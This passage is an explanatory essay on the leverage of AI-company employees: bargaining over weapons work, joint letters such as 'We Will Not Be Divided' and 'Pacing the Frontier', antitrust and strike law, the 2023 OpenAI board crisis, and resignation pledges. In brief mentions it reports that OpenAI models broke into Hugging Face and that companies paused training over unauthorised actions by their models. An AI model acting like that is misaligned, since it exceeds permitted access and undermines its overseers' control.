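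In Britain the company could refuse to negotiate over the clause, since it is not about pay, hours or holidays. Whether a strike to obtain it would be lawful would depend on Denning's reasoning and the teachers' case. If the company agreed, the right could become part of each employee's contract, which matters because British collective agreements are not usually legally binding in themselves. The clause would also need to define "work on" and name someone to settle disagreements, or managers could describe a weapons project as general research.

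A demand about weapons work could be written as a workload and retraining term: "Staff who leave a weapons project will keep their pay for six months while they retrain, and the company will not increase their colleagues' hours to cover the work." American law would almost certainly require the company to bargain over this, since it deals with pay, hours and transfers. In Britain the company would have to negotiate over the pay and hours but not the retraining, although it must regularly consult the union about training if the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has imposed a bargaining procedure. A strike over pay and hours would clearly be a trade dispute. The company could still build the weapon, and the term would mainly help people who wanted to refuse but could not afford to.

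A union could ask for all three, but striking for them together would be risky. A British judge would have to decide what the dispute was mainly about, and leaflets calling on the company to cancel a military contract would make the workload term look like a pretext. An American union would face a similar problem if it refused to sign a contract that lacked the company policy. A union would be safer bargaining over the refusal right and the retraining term, and pursuing the policy separately through petitions or legislation.

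## Letters and petitions across rival companies

If Google agreed to keep its AI out of weapons, an army could still buy a similar model from another company. After Google's staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, the company declined to renew its part of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft took it over (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). An executive can therefore tell objectors that refusing would cost the company money and protect nobody. Staff at rival companies have tried to answer this argument with joint letters, most prominently in February and July 2026.

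### What a joint letter can change

Suppose an army asks two AI companies, A and B, to drop their limits on military use, and each must answer without knowing the other's answer. For each outcome, the table shows a score for A and then for B, based on money, reputation and the ability to keep staff. The scores are made up to illustrate the choice.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
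| **A accepts** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both companies refuse, the army has no other supplier and must buy on their terms, which is the best outcome for them. If only one refuses, it loses the contract to its rival. If both accept, they share the business but upset some of their staff and customers.

A's best answer depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B is equally likely to refuse or accept, refusing is worth 2 on average (half of 4) and accepting is worth 2.5 (half of 3 plus half of 2). If A puts the chance that B will refuse at 80%, refusing is worth 3.2 and accepting 2.8. Refusing is the better choice when A puts that chance above two-thirds. Both companies would do better by refusing together, but each may accept because it expects the other to. A joint letter can help by showing A's executives that many of B's staff oppose the deal, which may raise their estimate enough for them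 to refuse. It may have the same effect on B's executives.

The letter does not change the scores, though. Suppose the contract is so valuable that a company accepting alone scores 5 instead of 3. A then does better by accepting even if it is certain that B will refuse, since 5 beats 4. If B accepts, A also does better by accepting, since 2 beats 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI race. Escaping it requires changing the scores, for instance through a law that binds both companies or a credible threat by employees to resign.

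Extra rivals make cooperation harder even with the original scores. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven AI suppliers, so each had six rivals. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all six would refuse would be about 26%.

A letter from company B's staff is also indirect evidence of what B will do, because B's executives will make the decision. Company A's executives should change their estimate of B only as far as they think the staff can influence that decision.

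### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a revised contract for the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful use", Nolan reports.

Staff at Google and OpenAI, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon, responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". A blog post, mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), reports that they claimed the government had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. That law lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The staff accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that its rival would give in. They argued that this could work only "if none of us know where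 the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The first version of the payoff table uses the same reasoning, in that better information can lead both companies to refuse.

According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signers wanted the leaders of both companies to "continue to refuse" permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". They believed neither company had yet agreed to these uses, so they were asking executives to keep a position, which is usually easier than getting them to reverse one.

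The organisers confirmed that each signer currently worked at one of the two companies, but let signers withhold their names from the public. About half were named when Engadget counted. Verification makes anonymous signatures more credible, since otherwise anyone could fake them. But it also means anonymous signers have to trust the organisers to protect their proof of employment.

The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget soon found more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and by 28 February mr-branding had counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The total was close to 900 by 10 March, according to Nolan, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at nearly a thousand. Most of the signers came from Google because it is much larger. The 93 OpenAI signers were about 2% of the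 roughly 4,500 people OpenAI employed that March, while the 573 from Google were well under 1% of its workforce.

Other groups wrote at the same time. More than 100 of Google's AI staff asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt Anthropic's two limits for Gemini, Google's own model, The Decoder reports. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes two coalitions of workers who wanted their companies to join Anthropic in refusing. One coalition, of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, shrewdly extended its demand to "the frontier labs they invest in". Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and an investor that refuses a contract itself may still profit when a company it part-owns accepts one.

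### What the companies and the government did next

At first OpenAI's position seemed close to that of the signers. Engadget reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo with the same red lines as Anthropic's. Then Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and within hours OpenAI had its own deal. Nolan writes that OpenAI seemed to have agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected. The AI Safety Newsletter states that the contract OpenAI eventually agreed to allows autonomous "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Altman said the agreement respected both red lines, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Google reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in April.

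The administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. It had previously applied the label only to foreign companies. A penalty like this also shows rivals what might happen to them if they refuse alone. If the score for refusing alone falls from 0 to −3, company A must be more than 83% sure that B will refuse before refusing makes sense, up from 67%. The penalty therefore worked against the signers, who were trying to make each company more confident that the other would refuse.

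Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the designation in March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of people outside the case. Signing in a personal capacity, they argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. Unlike the open letter, the brief challenged the penalty, so it could have changed the incentives if it had helped persuade the judges. But even if a court removed the designation, it could not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's limits.

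The letter did not stop either company from making a deal. At least one person, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics work at OpenAI, left over the company's agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". At Google, about a thousand people signed another open letter to management, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests, which made organising harder. Workers can avoid that problem by using a public website that neither company controls, which may be one of the more lasting lessons of the February letter.

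### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was addressed to the US government and concerned the speed of AI development. In June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The letter appeared a week later, on 28 July. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of that research.

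They also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They were describing the prisoner's dilemma from the payoff table, in which learning more about a rival does not help. An outside authority could help if it were able to check that everyone has slowed down and penalise anyone who has not. The signers asked for work on the tools such an authority would need, but not for the authority itself.

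John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. A view is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A thousand researchers who each privately want a slowdown may do nothing if each thinks the rest would object. Schulman also wanted companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

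The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

### Who signed in July

A GitHub user's launch-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatories. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, some perhaps because their visas depended on their employer. The total reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

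More than five-sixths of those people had therefore signed by the end of the first day. The organisers seem to have collected most signatures in private, whereas most signers of the February letter joined after it was public. Collecting signatures privately protects the first signers, because nobody outside sees their names until hundreds of others have signed. The risk is a leak, and Bloomberg reported that the July letter was circulating before it came out.

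Andrew Trask divided each company's number of signers on the first evening by its headcount on LinkedIn (figures in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The table shows these percentages beside akrolsmir's launch-day counts.

| Company | Signers at launch | Share of all signers | Share of staff (LinkedIn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
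| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not calculated |

The percentages in the last column are shaky because LinkedIn counts anyone who claims to work at a company, including people who have left and never updated their profiles. It listed 10,473 staff at OpenAI, while the company's reported plan in March was to grow to about 8,000, which would make its share 4.4%. For Google, Trask used only Google DeepMind's headcount of 10,219, but the signers included people from Google Cloud and other divisions. DeepMind's true share must therefore be lower than 1.9%, unless its real headcount is also smaller.

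Anthropic's lead is large enough to survive these errors, but even there about nine in ten employees had not signed. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. This is a real weakness in a letter about coordination, because when a company's staff do not sign, its rivals learn nothing from the letter about what that company would do.

The signers also wanted quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted everyone to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would be well prepared. A researcher at a rival company could learn from the list that many people supported preparation, but not how many would support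 a slowdown.

### Objections to the July letter

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, reviewed the statement clause by clause. Soares welcomed its frankness about automated AI research but thought the letter as a whole was "softpedaling". Soares argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Soares also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which an ordinary reader could take to mean hacking incidents and a signer human extinction. Soares would have preferred a clause asking for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control.

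Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. How specific a letter should be depends on its purpose. A vague sentence with a thousand names can show a government that concern is widespread, but it is less useful to a rival's executives, who need to know what the signers would accept.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports three other complaints. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signers' companies "could just stop." Other critics suspected the big companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors, although The Next Web notes that this motive is unproven.

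The payoff table partly answers Sinofsky. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by going first. But any company that prefers to carry on can give the same excuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart. A chief executive could show good faith by accepting some disadvantage without waiting for rivals, for example by delaying a release until outside testers had finished.

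### What followed

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", and Anthropic linked the statement to its research on AI systems that speed up AI research. Endorsing it required little of either company. OpenAI also signed a letter with 234 other organisations, which Willison says Microsoft shepherded, urging the government not to restrict open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, but the company took a different line. On the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

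OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about five weeks after the letter. Axios described a continuing debate inside the company over how fast it could safely go. The release did not contradict the letter, because its signers had not yet asked anyone to slow down. That is one reason companies found the letter easy to endorse.

Before the July letter, the administration had argued that international governance of AI would hobble the United States against China. Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, tied the letter to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". Neither the discussions nor the bill amounts to the international effort that the signers wanted. By 9 September the White House had not published its own, much more modest framework for voluntary reviews of frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June.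 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI and its allies, urged the president to release it. The July signers had asked the government to build on existing work to monitor model releases, so they were relying on a process that the public could not yet inspect.

Two readers of Mowshowitz's article disagreed about whether such a letter can influence policy. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found public signals from experts very useful because they make it politically safer for officials to act. The other thought staff letters worked when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's employees had done in 2023 to bring Altman back, and expected this one to fail because the US government would not give up control of a military technology. The second reader's argument is stronger so far, because OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave,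 while the July signers made no threat.

### Petitions that chief executives sign

"Pacing the Frontier" is hard to describe as worker-led. Its list of signers begins with executives, the companies with the most signers endorsed it, and one of those companies helped with the wording. Most signers held no senior post, and they included a recruiter and a salesperson as well as researchers. Some criticised their employers. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". But although ordinary staff took part, nothing in the published material shows that they could have insisted on a stronger text.

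The February letter can much more plausibly be called worker-led, because staff asked their own executives for something those executives might not want to give. The amicus brief falls between the two, since Dean is both a Google employee and one of the company's most senior figures.

A chief executive's signature may be more useful for coordination between companies than a researcher's. Amodei has far more influence than any one engineer over how fast Anthropic trains its next model, so rivals can learn more from his signature about what Anthropic might do. An executive's signature is less clearly useful to staff. It makes signing safer for them and attracts attention, but executives are unlikely to sign a demand that would constrain them immediately, so organisers who want their names will probably have to ask for less. Organisers could publish a moderate statement for everyone and a separate,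 firmer one for staff, then compare the two lists to see how much support the firmer demand had.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Two of the July signers, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, named competition law as an obstacle to coordination. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output, and a pact to delay new models could look like a restriction on output.

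A safety motive may not protect such a pact from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was harmful. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down for safety's sake would face much the same objection. They could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a narrow safety standard, such as a common set of pre-release tests, improves the product without suppressing competition.

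Companies are much freer to lobby together. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act did not forbid railway companies to campaign jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist could therefore sign the same request to the government without much legal risk. Executives had to be more careful in responding to the February letter. Google's and OpenAI's executives could each have read it and separately decided to refuse the Pentagon without making an agreement, but if they had telephoned each other and promised to hold out, a prosecutor might have called it a boycott. Even a chief executive's public offer to slow down if a particular rival did the same could cause legal trouble, since the Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies for inviting competitors to collude.

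The government can remove much of this risk. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. The Defense Production Act, which the February signers feared, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption for AI safety.

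British law is similar. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring benefits and give consumers a fair share of them. In 2023 the UK regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, explained how it would apply these rules to agreements on environmental sustainability. AI companies would have to persuade the regulator to treat safety agreements as generously.

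### The exemption for labour

US antitrust law allows workers to make some agreements that their employers cannot. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act generally did not apply to a union acting in its own interest and not combining with non-labour groups. Without this exemption, an ordinary strike could count as a conspiracy to restrict the supply of labour. If employees of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with each other to refuse certain work, they would have a good argument that the exemption protected them, especially if their demands concerned their own duties.

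Staff could lose their protection from antitrust law by involving their employers. In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere, which sheltered the businesses from competition and gave the union's members work. The Supreme Court ruled that the union had lost its protection by helping businesses to suppress competition. A staff pledge to stop work on the largest models could lose protection in the same way if chief executives joined it, because a court might treat it as an agreement between the companies. Executives can sign a request to the government fairly safely, but staff would be safer keeping them out of any agreement to withhold work.

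Freelancers cannot count on the exemption either. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Freelance data workers who jointly refused assignments until their pay was raised might face the same problem, although agency employees would not.

### Striking in support of staff elsewhere

Secondary action is industrial action against an employer other than the one the workers are in dispute with. If OpenAI's staff were in dispute with OpenAI, a strike by Microsoft's engineers to make Microsoft cut off OpenAI's computing would be secondary action. Secondary action could be very effective because every frontier company depends on suppliers, but American and British law both restrict it severely.

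Since 1947, American law has restricted strikes meant to make a neutral employer stop doing business with someone else. In 1980 American dockers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and a company that imported Russian wood sued their union. The Supreme Court held in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) that this was an illegal secondary boycott, even though the dockers had political motives and wanted nothing from the importer. Two months later, in another case about the same protest, the Court held that federal judges could not simply order the dockers back to work, because a politically motivated stoppage could still be a labour dispute. A union may therefore be able to continue such a protest but have to pay damages.

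An AI company could try to use the 1982 ruling against its own staff. If a union struck to make Google drop a military customer, Google might argue that the union's real dispute was with the customer over the customer's conduct. The union would answer that its dispute was with Google over what its members had to work on. Its case would be stronger if it had asked for each member's right to refuse the work than if it had demanded that Google end the contract.

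In Britain, a union loses its usual protection from being sued if it organises secondary action, with a narrow exception for some lawful picketing. In *Dimbleby & Sons v National Union of Journalists* (1984), a union in dispute with one newspaper company told its members at another to stop supplying copy to a printing firm in the first company's group. The House of Lords treated the printing firm as a separate employer, even though the same people controlled it and the first company, so the union had no protection. An AI company that employs its researchers through one subsidiary and its cloud staff through another may therefore count as two employers, and staff in one could not safely strike in support of staff in the other.

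Workers at rival companies can strike at the same time if each group has its own dispute. Staff at Google DeepMind and at OpenAI's London office could each ask their own employer for a right to refuse weapons work. If both employers said no, a union could ballot each workforce separately, give each employer notice and call both strikes for the same day. Each dispute would have to qualify as a trade dispute, and it is uncertain whether a demand about weapons would.

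A joint letter avoids most of these difficulties because its signers neither stop work nor induce others to. The people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" could criticise the Pentagon, support a rival company and appeal to two employers at once without holding a ballot. But Google and OpenAI could also refuse their requests without losing any work.

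## Refusing work and threatening to leave

Google and OpenAI lost nothing by ignoring the staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided". When staff stop work or resign, the company loses their labour, and executives have to weigh that loss against the drawbacks of giving in. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed a decision by their board within five days by threatening to leave. Most resignations at AI companies have changed much less, largely because a company can replace one person far more easily than a whole team.

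### Estimating leverage

Workers' leverage depends on how many other people could do their work, and on how long it would take to replace any leavers those people couldn't cover for, including the time newcomers need to learn the system. It also depends on what each week of delay would cost the employer and how likely the workers are to carry out their threat. The expected cost of refusing their demand is the cost of their departure multiplied by that likelihood. An employer that cares only about money should give way if this is more than the demand itself would cost.

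AI companies do not publish these figures. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small pool of elite researchers whose departures interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, but does not estimate the delay. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

Suppose a team of 40 runs a company's largest training job, and some members threaten to leave unless the company gives up a military contract worth $60 million in profit. Ten people elsewhere in the company could step in immediately. Hiring and training replacements takes 16 weeks and costs $2 million per person. Each week of delay to the new model costs $40 million, and the team's speed is proportional to its size.

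If 30 people leave, the ten who stay and the ten who step in can keep the project going at half speed. After 16 weeks it is eight weeks behind, which costs $320 million, and recruitment adds $60 million, for a total of $380 million. The company should therefore concede if it thinks there is more than a 16% chance that all 30 will leave (60 divided by 380).

| What happens | Delay | Cost to the company | Chance of departure above which it should concede |
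|---|---|---|---|
| One person leaves | None | $2 million | It should refuse even if certain |
| Ten leave | None | $20 million | It should refuse even if certain |
| Thirty leave | 8 weeks | $380 million | 16% |
| Thirty leave, but AI fills half the gap | 4 weeks | $220 million | 27% |
| Thirty leave, AI fills half the gap, and each week of delay costs twice as much | 4 weeks | $380 million | 16% |

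The company loses 190 times as much from thirty departures as from one, because the ten substitutes can cover for the first ten people who leave. Workers therefore get most of their leverage from acting together.

A slowdown is harder to win than the end of a contract. At $40 million a week, a 12-week pause would cost the company $480 million, which is more than it would lose if all 30 people left. Even if it were certain they would leave, it should agree to a pause of at most nine and a half weeks.

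The company could also offer each of the 30 an extra $1 million to stay, which would cost half as much as giving up the contract. Google seems to have done something similar in 2017. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders were worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

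Executives also think beyond the immediate dispute. They may refuse a demand they could easily afford because they expect another one to follow.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board ran the non-profit that then controlled the company, and its duty to make sure AI benefited humanity took priority over investors' profits. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned that day.

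Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

Early on Monday, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to quit. Microsoft had offered jobs to all who wanted to leave, according to Wolfe's *OpenAI Basically Unionizes* (2023). The letter called on the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new independent directors and then resign. About 500 people had signed when it became public, and about 738 of some 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's dismissal three days earlier, also signed and said he regretted his part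 in it.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The staff had won their main demand, although they had also wanted D'Angelo to leave, and Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

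The staff's position was about as strong as it could be on each part of the estimate. Nobody could replace 96% of a frontier AI company's staff in time to save its products. Microsoft had promised to match the employees' pay, so they had little to lose by leaving. Some later told Business Insider that they had never wanted to work at Microsoft, but the board could not safely assume the staff were bluffing.

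The directors were not there to protect profits, so the cost of delay does not fully explain why they gave way. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But the employees were threatening to continue their work at Microsoft, where the non-profit would have had no control over it. For a board that wanted to govern the technology, this was probably worse than simply losing the staff.

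The crisis at OpenAI shows that staff can overrule the board of a frontier AI company, but that they might not use this power to make the company more cautious. They restored a chief executive dismissed by the board, which was responsible for protecting the company's mission, and they asked for no new safety measures. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

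Toner later said the board had been worried because Altman gave it no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and misled it about the company's safety standards (Lazzaro, 2024). The staff had not heard this when they signed, so they were not knowingly choosing Altman over safety. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees might have divided differently if the directors had explained their reasons on the first day.

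### Bargaining without a legal duty

Employers in Britain and probably the United States can lawfully refuse to negotiate over which customers they serve or which models they build. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that employees of AI companies should unionise anyway. Alexander thinks researchers are scarce enough to make a company negotiate without help from the law. OpenAI's staff made their company negotiate in 2023 with no union, ballot or legal right to bargain.

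Alexander also answers the objection that a rival will do whatever work the staff refuse. According to the summary in *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?* (Steinhorn, 2026), the objection carries less weight if unions at several companies boycott the same work together. Such a boycott would be a much firmer commitment than the February letter, because a rival's executives would need willing staff as well as a reason to accept the contract.

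The 2014 sale of DeepMind to Google is an early example of people with scarce skills winning terms that no law required. Lovely recounts that DeepMind's founders turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much. Google agreed to keep their technology away from armed forces and to put any human-level AI under an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015. The founders had more bargaining power than employees usually have because they were selling a company, but they still could not make Google keep its side of the deal.

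**Unvested shares** are the most obvious weakness in Alexander's argument. AI companies usually grant stock that vests over several years, and employees who leave forfeit whatever has not vested. Most of Anthropic's employees had worked there for less than two years when it filed to go public, so a large part of their stock had probably not vested. In the invented example, if each of the 30 people forfeited $3 million, they would together lose $90 million to stop a contract worth $60 million to the company. Managers would have good reason to doubt that all 30 would leave.

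A strike can reduce this problem, because strikers remain employees and may keep their unvested stock, depending on the terms of the grant. But since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), American employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. Replaced strikers keep only a right to return when a suitable job opens. This is a serious threat to most workers, but much less so to a team the company would struggle to replace.

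**Rivals ready to hire** make a researcher's threat to leave more believable, because they can compensate the researcher for lost stock. Axios reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Such moves are easier in California, where courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. In London, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some departing staff to such agreements for up to a year.

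Rivals' interest in hiring AI workers gives those workers more leverage for some demands than for others. A company may give up a military contract to avoid losing researchers to a competitor. But researchers who want slower development gain nothing by joining another frontier company, unless they have an agreement that covers the rival's staff too.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, disputes that staff are so scarce. Halberstadt argues that the big companies have plenty of talented applicants for alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend, so if one person turns down a job, someone just as good will take it. Halberstadt and Alexander could both be right, because filling one vacancy is much easier than replacing 30 people who know a half-finished training run. If so, scarcity gives a team leverage over its current project for a few months,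 but no lasting control over the company.

**AI that does the work** may remove even that leverage. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Lovely argued in May that researchers would lose their leverage once AI could fully automate AI research, because companies could then replace their most expensive staff with computer chips. Axios reported that some researchers share this worry and think time is running out for their expertise to command a premium.

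Partial automation could raise or lower their leverage, as the last two rows of the table show. If AI could fill half the gap left by the 30 people, the company should concede only if it thinks they are more than 27% likely to leave. But AI may also speed up research so much that each lost week costs the company twice as much, which would bring the threshold back to 16%. The few people who direct the automated work could therefore have the most leverage shortly before they lose it.

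Executives who expect to need fewer researchers next year may also make a promise now and break it later. Staff who plan to use their leverage therefore have reason to do so soon, and to ask for terms that will still bind the company when it no longer needs them. Jacobin argues that tech workers can find new sources of leverage only by waging struggles at work. Learning this way is risky, because managers who have seen one threat fail are less likely to believe the next.

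Lovely thinks AI workers can strongly influence whether their employer takes a Pentagon contract, but probably cannot turn it away from automating human work. In the invented example, the 30 people could likewise stop the contract but not win a 12-week pause. Alexander's argument is therefore much more convincing for demands about how AI is used than for demands about how fast it is developed.

### Resigning alone

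Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a long social media post. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to be first because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that he worried that people were underestimating AI's capabilities.

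Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Giving up the options made his warning more believable. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because someone who did not mean the warning would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice.

Two of Coxon's colleagues openly backed parts of his account while keeping their jobs at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

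Effects on what the companies built are much harder to find. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, but Nolan attributes this to the incidents and partly to staff concerns such as those in the July letter. OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, and Anthropic went ahead with its flotation in November. In the invented example, one resignation costs the company only the expense of hiring a replacement. Coxon's resignation also brought publicity, but it probably cost Anthropic little more than that expense.

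Earlier resignations have a similar record. Individuals who resign have been better at revealing information than at stopping projects. About a dozen people left Google over Project Maven in 2018, but thousands of their colleagues had also signed a petition, so nobody can say how much the departures added to the pressure on the company. People who left OpenAI in 2024 had a clearer success. They helped to expose contracts that silenced departing employees, and the company then dropped them. Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement in 2026 drew attention to the deal but did not end it.

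### Conditional pledges

Few people want to resign alone. A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if an agreed number of others make the same promise. It could let many workers with private doubts make a collective threat without anyone having to go first.

Such a pledge might work as follows. Staff agree on a "red line", such as releasing a model before outside testers have finished with it. Each person signs with a trusted third party, which checks that the signer works at the company and keeps the name secret. Nobody is bound until the number of signatures reaches the threshold. The third party then tells the employer how many people have signed, but not who they are. If the company crosses the red line, the signers resign together.

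The threshold has to be high enough to influence the company's decision. In the team of 40, ten departures would cause no delay. At least 13 people would have to leave before their departure cost the company more than the $60 million contract, and the number would be higher if managers doubted that everyone would go. But a very high threshold may never be reached, and the company could offer a few signers more money to drop out.

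Choosing the red line is harder than choosing the number. People will not give up millions of dollars over a minor breach, so managers would not believe a pledge that required it. A pledge triggered only by a disaster would be more believable but would take effect too late. Companies would also look for loopholes. If the red line were the "release" of an untested model, executives might call the launch a preview. Signers could let the third party decide whether the company had crossed the line, but they would then have to trust it with their careers.

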